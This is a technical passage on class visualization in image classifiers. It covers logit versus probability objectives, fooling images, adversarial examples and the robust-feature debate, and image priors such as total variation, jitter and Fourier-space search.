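For the toy photograph, with probabilities of 0.615 for cat, 0.373 for dog and 0.011 for house, the gradient of the cat logit with respect to the activations is (2, −1, 0). The gradient of the cat log-probability is about (0.22, −0.21, −0.02). Fur affects the logit twice as strongly as straight edges do, but the two affect the log-probability about equally because fur also raises the dog logit. Windows do not affect the cat logit, but they slightly lower the log-probability because they raise the house logit.

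The toy network also shows what worried Simonyan and colleagues. If the activations change from (2, 1, 0) to (1.4, 0, 0), the cat logit falls from 3 to 2.8, but the dog logit falls further, from 2.5 to 2.1, so the probability of "cat" rises from 0.615 to 0.66. Losing fur alone would have reduced the probability, but losing the straight edges increased it by more.

On the other hand, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to maximize the logit of "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit of "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. The impala logit can even end up higher. In the toy network, if the dog weights were 3, −1 and 0, the best input for the cat logit would score 10 for cat and 14 for dog. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing the softmax probability or its logarithm to see what distinguishes a class from the others.

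#### How the gradient fades

In the average of differences, the term for class c is zero and the weights of the remaining terms add up to 1 − p_c, so the gradient of the log-probability shrinks toward zero as p_c approaches 1. If we multiply the toy photograph's activations by ten, the probability of "cat" is 0.993 and the gradient of the log-probability is about (0.003, −0.003, 0), roughly 64 times shorter than before. The gradient of the logit is still (2, −1, 0).

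This fading is sometimes useful. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to recognize when a partly generated image has strayed from the path to a realistic picture, and use the gradient of its log-probability to push the image back. The push fades once the image reaches the right class. In a search for a class visualization, though, the same fading slows a log-probability search as soon as the network is nearly certain, however little the image looks like the object.

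The gradient of the probability p_c is p_c times the gradient of log p_c. In a network with 1,000 classes, p_c may start near 0.001, so the gradient of p_c is tiny at the start of the search as well as when the network is nearly certain of the class. The gradients of p_c and log p_c always point in the same direction, so a search with steps of fixed length and no penalty would follow the same path with either objective.

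#### What the experiments show

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability. They found the results "not visually prominent" and took this as confirming their explanation. Olah and colleagues agree that logits give better-looking images, but they offer a rival explanation, that the softmax is harder to optimize through. To test it, they maximized the log-probability, which avoids the tiny gradients at low probabilities, but this seemed to work no better than maximizing the probability itself.

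That counts against one version of the rival explanation but does not settle the matter, because a log-probability search still slows down near certainty and so may stop before the object has taken shape. If Simonyan and colleagues are right, an image made by maximizing the probability should have a high probability, a modest logit for the target class and unusually low logits for the others. If the softmax is the obstacle, the search should often fail to reach a high probability at all. Both groups reported only how the pictures looked, but recording the logits during both kinds of search would show which happens.

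Zhu and Cangelosi ran the search on logits for four newer networks, from MobileNet (about 4.2 million weights) through InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (about 86 million). All four produced images with red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple". MobileNet tended to repeat the object several times across the image, InceptionV3's images were more coherent, and the transformer's were more diffuse, without clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat Simonyan and colleagues' reason for using logits but ran no search on probabilities, so their results show that logits still work on a transformer but not whether probabilities would do worse.

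Researchers who make heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph that contribute most to a class score, also have to choose between logits and probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that class activation maps do better with probabilities, that methods that add up gradients along a path between two images do better with logits, and that the results of plain gradient methods fluctuate. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, found drawbacks in both scores and proposed a third instead. These findings need not carry over to a search that starts from noise, because a heatmap explains a given photograph, where the network may already be nearly certain.

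### Adding the same function to every logit

A more basic objection to the logit is that softmax ignores any number added to all the logits, even one that differs from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, compare a network with logits z_c(x) to one with logits z_c(x) + g(x), where g is any function of the image. The two networks assign the same probabilities to every image and have the same training error, but the gradients of their logits differ by ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit means nothing on its own.

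Suppose g is −3 times fur in the toy network. The cat weights become −1, −1 and 0, the dog weights −1.5, −0.5 and 0, and the house weights −4, 1 and 2. The class probabilities stay the same for every photograph. But with λ = 0.25, the input that maximizes the cat logit moves from (4, −2, 0) to (−2, −2, 0), so it now has less fur than average.

#### The reply from training

The objection shows that such a network could exist, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. As the last section explained, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits sums to zero across classes, so gradient steps do not change the average class weight vector. That average is small before training, because averaging independent random weights over 1,000 classes leaves about 3% of the typical size of a single weight. Weight decay then shrinks it further, as Kunin and colleagues measured in VGG-16.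 The average logit is the average class weight vector times h (plus the average bias), so it should stay close to zero, which makes a large g unlikely.

Other works support parts of this reply. *Distillation with Errors* (2026) proves that the gradient adds up to zero for any error that depends on the logits only through the softmax, so the reply is not limited to cross-entropy. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) shows that the average class weight vector keeps its initial value when training with a very high softmax temperature, but decays to zero when a squared error replaces the softmax. In *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2021) computed the average logit of untrained ResNets over 6,000 random initializations and found values between −0.0002 and 0.025. But positive and negative values could cancel in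 an average over so many networks. They also infer that the average logit never changes during training, which is too strong, because the average class weight vector stays fixed but h does not, so the average logit of a given image can still change.

A simple precaution is to subtract the average of all the logits from z_c and maximize the difference, called the centered logit. Adding g to every logit also adds g to the average, so the difference doesn't change. The centered logit equals the average of log(p_c / p_k) over all classes k, so it is determined by the network's probabilities. When all the classes are equally probable, as they roughly are at the start of many searches, the centered logit and the log-probability have the same gradient. Later, the log-probability gradient gives more weight to the strongest rivals, while the centered logit's gradient still weights all of them equally.

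For the toy network with λ = 0.25, the three objectives have these best inputs:

| Objective | Best input (fur, straight edges, windows) | Best input after subtracting 3 × fur from every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | (4, −2, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) |
| Cat logit minus the average logit | (2.33, −1.67, −1.33) | (2.33, −1.67, −1.33) |
| Log-probability of "cat" | (0.56, −0.49, −0.13) | (0.56, −0.49, −0.13) |

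The input found by maximizing the log-probability is much smaller because the gradient shrinks while the penalty does not. The probability of "cat" at this input is only 0.61.

#### Where the reply stops

The zero-sum gradient also means that the training error has exactly zero gradient with respect to a number added equally to every logit, so training cannot remove such an addition once a network has one. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet in this way. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities did not change, and neither did heatmaps based on them. Heatmaps based on logits, however, now highlighted the top-left corner whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze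 or a dog. Lerma and Lucas did not run a search for class visualizations, but a search on these logits would strongly favor images that fill the top-left corner, whatever the class.

Someone has to build that alteration on purpose, but rounding errors can produce a common function by accident. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained for a very long time without weight decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit leads all the others by more than about 16, the computer rounds the correct class's gradient to exactly zero, while the small gradients of the wrong classes stay nonzero. The gradients no longer sum to zero, so every step moves the average class weight vector away from the average of the penultimate activations. Those activations in turn shift away from the average class weight vector, and both grow exponentially. As a result, four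 kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 had sudden jumps in training error in all 20 runs, although a ResNet18 did not. Liu and colleagues eliminated the jumps by subtracting the average from the logit gradient, which restores the zero sum. Earlier work had already found that weight decay helps, so the problem is less likely with the standard ImageNet recipes.

The reply is weakest for language models, whose classes are words or pieces of words. Some words are far more common than others, and this alone can give the class weight vectors a large shared part. In a model with 110 million weights that Liu and colleagues trained on web text, the average logit reached 183 after 100,000 steps. When they computed the error more precisely, the average was even larger, 498, so rounding was not the cause. It is therefore better to subtract the average before maximizing a raw logit in such a model.

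#### The logit as a hidden model of images

Srinivas and Fleuret make a second argument, which the zero-sum gradient does not address. If the classes are equally common and we treat exp(z_c(x)), suitably rescaled, as the probability of image x among images of class c, Bayes' rule gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Every softmax classifier therefore contains an implicit generative model, and the image with the highest logit for a class is the most probable image of that class under the model. Training error depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training does not require the implicit model to resemble real images.

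One study used an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 to test how class visualizations depend on the match between real images and the density model implicit in the classifier's logits. The researchers trained one version with an extra term that pulls the implicit model toward the real images, one with a term that pushes it away, and one with a penalty on large input gradients. They then made class visualizations from each version by gradient ascent on the logits and had a separately trained classifier label the results.

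| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Visualizations that the other classifier assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Implicit model pulled toward real images | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Implicit model pushed away from real images | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks' accuracies differ by at most 6 percentage points, but the share of visualizations that the other classifier recognized ranges from 16% to 80%. The recognizability of a class visualization therefore depends heavily on properties of the network that its accuracy barely reflects. The extra terms also changed the predictions, so they did more than add g, and subtracting the average logit would not remove the differences. The standard network's implicit model even assigned higher probabilities to images with added noise than to the real ones.

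Changing the objective to the probability does not fully solve the problem either. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the training error hardly changes its value but can change its gradient a great deal. An oscillation with a height of 0.001 that completes a cycle every 0.006 units of pixel brightness changes the error by at most 0.001 but the gradient by up to about 1. The true gradient is almost zero for images that the network classifies with near certainty, so the gradient of such an oscillation can easily be much larger.

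## Why an unconstrained search returns unrecognizable images

Without constraints, gradient ascent usually produces an image of noise and fine repeating patterns, yet this image has a very high score. *Feature Visualization* reports that a longer search also brings out some of what a unit detects, but high-frequency patterns, which change from pixel to pixel, still dominate the image. Researchers disagree about whether this noise is a defect or an accurate picture of what drives the class score.

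### Evolving images for a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had hoped to produce recognizable images. They used two classifiers, a LeNet trained on MNIST digits (0.94% error) and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet (42.6% error). They searched with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's output probabilities but no gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher than the current best for any class, it replaces that image.

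They represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, an image is a list of pixel values, which start as random noise and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, an image is a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network or CPPN, that takes a pixel's position (x, y) and outputs its color. Its units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians. Passing x through a Gaussian makes the picture symmetric from left to right, and passing y through a sine repeats a pattern from top to bottom, so one mutation can change the whole picture in a regular way. CPPNs can produce recognizable images. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred some by choosing the pictures they liked, and AlexNet's top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen.

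On digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations with both encodings. The directly encoded images looked like static. The CPPN images had more structure, but people could not recognize them as digits either. Those for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

The search was harder on ImageNet, where the directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on validation photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so the CPPN images could not be distinguished from these photographs by confidence.

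Many CPPN images contained a feature typical of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The pattern often repeated across the image, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence usually fell a little. They inferred that the networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

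Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to evolve images for. One possible reason is that ImageNet has so many photographs of them that the network fits them better. Another is that the scores of similar breeds tend to rise together, which keeps each breed's softmax probability down. The experiments did not distinguish between these explanations.

Gradient ascent on the probability produced a third kind of fooling image. Starting from the average training photograph plus faint noise, it reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognizable.

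### Do the images fool other networks?

Only some of the images depend on quirks of one network. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one ImageNet classifier and ran them through a second that differed only in its random starting weights. On average, the two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and GoogLeNet gave it to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Guessing among 1,000 classes would match about 0.1%.

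Averaging the outputs of three networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Retraining on fooling images

On MNIST, adding a class for fooling images and retraining did not stop the search from finding new ones. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 evolved images into an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved images against that network, added some of them to the class, and trained again, continuing for 15 rounds. By the last round, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%.

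On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images as a new class cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new class had to be about seven times as large as an ordinary one. The retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images as fooling images, so it had partly learned to detect the style of CPPN pictures rather than whether they showed an object.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated these searches on AlexNet and two later networks, and added a much simpler one. It starts from a black image and repeatedly sets one random color channel of one random pixel to a random value, keeping the change only if the probability of the target class rises. The table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the number of images tried per class in brackets.

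| Network | Pixel by pixel (8,000) | Pixel by pixel (50,000) | CPPN patterns (2,000) | SPOOF (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 99.61% |

The median for pixel-by-pixel images in 2014 was therefore low largely because the search stopped early. The vision transformer was the easiest of the three models to fool with unstructured pixels. The SPOOF images are also almost entirely black, with only 1.25% of pixels differing from black for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16.

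Retraining with an extra fooling class helped much less in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. With 150,000 tries per class, SPOOF again reached medians above 97% on all three networks, and the median for CPPN patterns on AlexNet fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. But they retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network. If a fooling image's penultimate activations closely resemble those of real photographs, a new last layer has little information for telling them apart.

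Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, build the extra class into training. After every pass through the data, they train a generator (a network that turns random numbers into images) to produce images for each class of the current classifier, and move the images with the most uncertain labels into a "garbage" class. During training, the generated images change from noise into recognizable examples of the classes. Classifiers trained on MNIST or on small pictures of clothing rejected images from other datasets almost perfectly. Such images are probably easier to reject than images that a search has fitted to the finished network, so this result does not overturn the one from the 15 rounds on MNIST.

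### Class regions reach far beyond the photographs

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a discriminative model only has to separate the classes. Its region for "cat" is all the inputs for which the cat logit is the highest. Photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of that region, and the rest can extend far from any training photograph. An image deep inside the region can get a higher confidence than any photograph of a real cat because it is further from the boundary with the other classes.

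In a single-layer network that maps the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to 10 scores, the image can change in at least 774 independent directions without changing any score. These directions span the null space of the weights. You can add any combination of them to a handwritten 3, even one that makes the digit unrecognizable, without changing the network's output.

Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, use this fact to run classifiers backward, a process called network inversion. They start from the desired probabilities and undo the softmax, then each layer's nonlinear function and weighted sums, adding a random null-space vector at every layer. They did this for fully connected networks of 1, 2 and 6 layers, which were 91.5% to 96.9% accurate on MNIST. For two vision transformers fine-tuned on MNIST, ViT-tiny (95.7% accurate) and DINOv3-Base (99.8%), they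 started from a random image and used a standard equation-solving method to reach the desired output. Every image they report had a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images for the one-layer network still looked a little like digits. Those for the deeper networks looked random, especially the ones for DINOv3-Base, the most accurate network.

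Some of this randomness comes from the method, which deliberately adds noise in the fully connected networks. The experiment shows that such images exist, but a search that follows the gradient won't necessarily end at them. Still, gradient ascent from random noise has a similar problem. In the toy network, the cat logit does not depend on windows, so a search that starts with 5 units of windows also ends with 5. Only a penalty on intense pixels, or a similar constraint, would remove them.

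In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a generator against fixed convolutional classifiers for digits, clothing, house numbers and the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The classifiers labeled the generator's images with near-perfect confidence, although the images looked distinctly different from the training data. These networks were small, and their images were at most 32 × 32 pixels. Gupta and colleagues provide the recent evidence on full-sized ImageNet classifiers.

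Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might avoid the problem because it could flag a fooling image by its low probability p(x). They could not test this on ImageNet with the generative models of the time.

### Adversarial examples and small effects that add up

The same gradient can also produce an adversarial example, which is an input changed very slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. To make one from a photograph of a cat, we can follow the gradient that raises the "house" score, just as in a class visualization, but start from the photograph and stop while the change is still too small to notice.

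Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes work because networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose each pixel value may change by at most ε. The most damaging change to a weighted sum moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score changes by

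ε × m × n

As the number of pixel values n grows, the change per pixel stays the same but the effect on the score keeps growing. With 150,528 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. This multiplies the class's odds relative to a class whose score stays the same by more than 360. If we instead chose each pixel's direction by coin toss, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically change by only about 0.015.

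For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace the weights with the gradient of the training error J at the photograph x:

change = ε × sign(∇J)

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes a single backward pass. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the gradient of the score was (6, −3). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 adds 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 to the score. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method made a one-layer softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits easily.

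The argument also covers fooling images, because such scores become extreme far from the training data, as the second section explained. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to the deeper MNIST network, which gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of them. A network whose units respond only near particular points in the input space made no such errors. On CIFAR-10, one step along the gradient from random noise produced a fooling image for a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for "frog" and 24.7% for "airplane".

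The geometric patterns in the CPPN images seem to come from the search and not to be necessary for high scores. The SPOOF results support this for ImageNet. So the look of a class visualization depends on the search method as well as the network.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the near-linear explanation. It counted the network's linear regions between a photograph and its adversarial version and found many, more than in random directions. This rules out a strict reading of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear over that distance. But many small effects could still add up, because the score can keep rising through many regions if their gradients are similar, and a single gradient step would rarely produce an adversarial image if they were not.

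A generative model can still be fooled by small adversarial changes to an image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that had learned to model MNIST digits as well as to label them, and such changes raised its error rate to 97.5%. The experiment measured only the model's labels, so it did not test Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion to look at p(x), the probability the model assigns to the image itself.

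### Checkerboard gradients

Convolutional networks also add a repeating pattern to the gradient, because many of their layers are strided, meaning that the small window of weights moves more than one position at a time. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this affects the backward pass. If the window is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on, so pixels 3 and 5 belong to two windows and pixel 4 to only one. Back-propagation adds the contributions from every window that contains a pixel. If all the weights are 1 and the score is the sum of the outputs, the gradient from pixel 3 onward is 2, 1, 2, 1, and so on.

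In two dimensions the factors multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each step of gradient ascent adds this grid to the image. Trained weights can reduce the unevenness but rarely remove it, and several strided layers produce grids at several scales. Max pooling makes a less regular pattern because the backward pass sends the gradient only to the largest activation in each window.

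Odena and colleagues speculate that the extra influence of some pixels also makes adversarial examples worse, but they did not test this. Uneven overlap cannot be the whole explanation for unrecognizable images. The fully connected networks that Pattichis and colleagues inverted have no strides or pooling. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, yet it was the easiest network for Gupta and colleagues to fool with scattered pixels. *Feature Visualization* calls strides and pooling an important part of the cause, but says the high-frequency patterns are not fully understood.

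### Are the patterns real features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of the noise is real evidence about the class that people do not use, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a kind of mistake. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst small change to each image. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust. Training to reduce error rewards robust and non-robust features alike.

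"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment that trained a network on images whose labels matched only small adversarial changes. Each CIFAR-10 training photograph, say of a dog, was altered slightly until an ordinary classifier labeled it "cat", and was then stored with the label "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabeled. A new network trained on these images got 63.3% of ordinary test photographs right, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and the new network still got 43.7% right. The adversarial changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

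If this is right, some of the noise in an unconstrained search reflects features the network uses, and an image prior that removes the noise hides those features. Ilyas and colleagues draw this conclusion and argue that making explanations both legible and faithful requires changing how the network is trained, for example by training a robust classifier.

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that contain no such evidence. He searched for changes that made one CIFAR-10 network give the target label while ten other networks kept the correct one. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original network but only 0.8% on a newly trained one, where ordinary adversarial examples succeeded 52.1% of the time. A network trained on his examples with the wrong labels classified only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly,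 compared with 23.7% for a network trained the same way on ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and that the result strengthens the link between patterns that transfer to other networks and patterns that are useful.

In a later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general. They built one set of images from the robust features of Tiny-ImageNet and another from its non-robust features, and used each to train networks in several ways. They then fitted a last layer to the labels and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on the original photographs. With ordinary training on labels, the non-robust images gave 65% of the original accuracy. With contrastive learning, which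 trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same image, they gave 7%, compared with 78% for the robust images. With diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, they gave 14%, compared with 86%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one way of training. This weakens the claim that these features are general facts about cats and dogs, but it matters little for a class visualization of an ordinary classifier, because a shortcut that the classifier uses helps drive its score.

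Patterns that look like noise may also be partly meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are therefore entangled with features that people recognize.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often adversarial examples exploit a bug in one network and how often they alter features that networks share. For each adversarial example made against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they checked whether the average output of four identically trained networks also changed. If it barely changed, they counted the example as a bug. Bugs were common when the allowed change to the image was very small, but beyond a certain size most adversarial examples altered shared features.

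They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and color changes used in training to the adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those constructed not to transfer to other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label. This suggests that randomly shifting the image during a search for a class visualization would remove much of the noise peculiar to one network, but leave predictive patterns that people cannot see.

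## Constraints written by hand: smoothness, random shifts and image statistics

Nearly all class visualizations that people can recognize come from a search with an image prior. The simplest priors are handwritten rules, such as "neighboring pixels usually have similar colors". Such a rule suppresses noise, but it also suppresses any real evidence that breaks the rule, and it can shape parts of the image that the classifier barely influenced. *Feature Visualization* arranges priors on a scale from weak to strong. Weak priors leave images close to adversarial examples, while strong priors give more realistic images but may show things that only accompany the causes of a high score.

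### Penalties on intense pixels

Simonyan and colleagues subtracted λ‖x‖² from the logit. Nguyen and colleagues instead multiplied the whole image by 1 − γ at every step, with γ = 0.001 in some runs. With a step size of ε, the penalty multiplies the image by 1 − 2ελ at each step, so the two procedures match when γ = 2ελ.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, penalized the sixth power of pixel values instead of the square. They were reconstructing photographs from a network's activations, but the same penalty works when searching for an input that maximizes a class score. With the sixth power, a pixel at half the typical intensity adds 1/64 of the typical penalty, and one at twice the typical intensity adds 64 times as much. With squares, the factors are 1/4 and 4. The sixth power therefore penalizes ordinary pixels very little compared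 with extreme ones. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) added a hard limit at twice the typical intensity. It kept the penalty because, with the hard limit alone, many pixels ended up at the limit.

These penalties stop the search from raising the score just by increasing the contrast, but they do little to reduce noise. Shuffling all the pixels of an image leaves the penalty unchanged, so static is penalized as much as a smooth shape made of the same pixel values. The penalties also pull images toward the average photograph, which mutes strong colors and contrasts even when a class such as "zebra" may depend on them.

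Nguyen and colleagues also tried setting the faintest 20% of pixels to zero at each step. This removes weak background patterns, so an object can appear alone even if its surroundings added a little to the score.

### Total variation

Total variation measures how much neighboring pixels differ. For an image with values x_{i,j} in row i and column j, Mahendran and Vedaldi penalize

Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2}

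where the sum runs over all pixels and β sets how the penalty treats sharp edges. Suppose the brightness rises by 1 from left to right. If it rises in a single jump, the penalty is 1 for any β. If it rises in four steps of 0.25, the penalty is still 1 with β = 1, but only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 with β = 2. So β = 1 allows sharp edges, and β = 2 favors gradual ones.

Setting β = 1 produced isolated bright or dark spikes. The penalty for a uniform patch is then roughly its height times its perimeter, so a tall spike one pixel wide incurs little penalty. Pooling and strided layers also give some pixels more influence than others, and the spikes form at those pixels. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes, but Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the result as washed out.

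This prior assumes that images consist of smooth or flat patches. It suppresses static and checkerboards very effectively, but it also suppresses fur, whiskers and other fine texture. It can add flat areas of color that make an object look more like a cartoon than the classifier requires. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that total variation alone gave fairly good class visualizations, but shows no images from those trials. Its procedure runs 100 rounds of smoothing after each step that raises the score.

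### Blurring

Another way to suppress fine patterns is to blur the image slightly after every step, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Suppose each blur replaces every pixel in a row with 90% of its own value plus 5% of each neighbor's. A pattern that alternates between bright and dark from pixel to pixel keeps 80% of its strength through each blur, while a wave that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 99.5%. If the gradient adds the same amount to both at every step, the alternating pattern levels off at 4 times that amount and the slow wave at about 203 times.

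Blurring is therefore equivalent to a separate squared penalty on each frequency, with the largest penalties on the finest patterns. The blur has the same strength whatever the step size, so smaller steps make the prior stronger. Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the prior this way for one set of images, lowering the step size and blurring a little more.

Edges contain high frequencies too, so blurring softens the outline of a cat along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbors of similar color, preserves edges somewhat better. Some researchers blur the gradient instead of the image, which still lets fine patterns build up if the gradient consistently reinforces them over many steps.

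### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

A different approach is to alter the image at random before each step, and to look for an image that scores highly on average:

maximize the average of S_c(τ(x)) over random alterations τ

The search does not compute this average. It draws one new alteration at each step, and the effects average out over many steps.

Random shifts, or jitter, suppress single-pixel patterns because a pattern that raises the score in one position may lower it when it moves by one pixel. A wave that repeats every 100 pixels hardly changes under the same shift. Jitter also evens out the checkerboard in the gradient. In the last section's example, neighboring pixels had gradients of 4, 2, 2 and 1. Averaging over all shifts of the grid gives every pixel (4 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

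Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures for the "tree frog" logit of AlexNet. Total variation and blurring make an image softer, but jitter can leave sharp edges in place because it favors patterns that still raise the logit after a small shift and does not directly penalize fine detail.

Jitter is based on the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves, grows or tilts a little. This is nearly always true in photographs, but a classifier may still score the changed image differently. If a vision transformer's score for a class depended on how a texture lined up with its patch borders, jitter would hide this. The search would return only features that still raise the score after the shifts, so the classifier would look more tolerant of movement than it is.

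### Searching in Fourier space

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, which are patterns of parallel stripes. Each wave has a direction, a frequency (how closely spaced its stripes are), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). In photographs, magnitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency.

Instead of changing pixels, the search can change a number z for each wave and compute the image from

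x = F⁻¹(w × z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w is a fixed weight for each frequency, larger for slow waves. A common choice is w = 1/frequency. If g is the rate at which the score rises with the strength of a wave, then it rises with z at the rate wg. A gradient step of size ε changes z by εwg, which changes the wave's strength in the image by εw²g. A wave that repeats every 20 pixels has 10 times the weight of one that repeats every 2 pixels, so it grows 100 times as fast for the same g. With Adam, which gives every z a step of roughly the same size, it grows about 10 times as fast.

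This changes the path of gradient ascent but not where the optima lie. Every image corresponds to exactly one set of z values, and because w is never zero, wg is zero exactly where g is zero. For example, let a be the strength of a slow wave and b that of a fast one, and let the objective be a + b − 0.25a² − 0.25b², which peaks at a = b = 2. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary gradient ascent from zero raises both to 1.89 in 10 steps. If the weights are 1 for the slow wave and 0.1 for the fast one, 10 steps raise a to 1.89 but b only to 0.05. After 2,000 steps, b reaches 1.99.

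This objective has one peak, so the path affects only how far the search gets before it stops. A deep network's score has many peaks, and a different path can end at a different one. Changing the coordinates of a search in this way is called preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the searches had not finished. But even with every other constraint turned off, searching in Fourier space seemed to give fewer fine patterns.

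The red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. The search therefore adjusts three mixtures of the colors that are uncorrelated in the training photographs, and a fixed matrix converts them back to red, green and blue.

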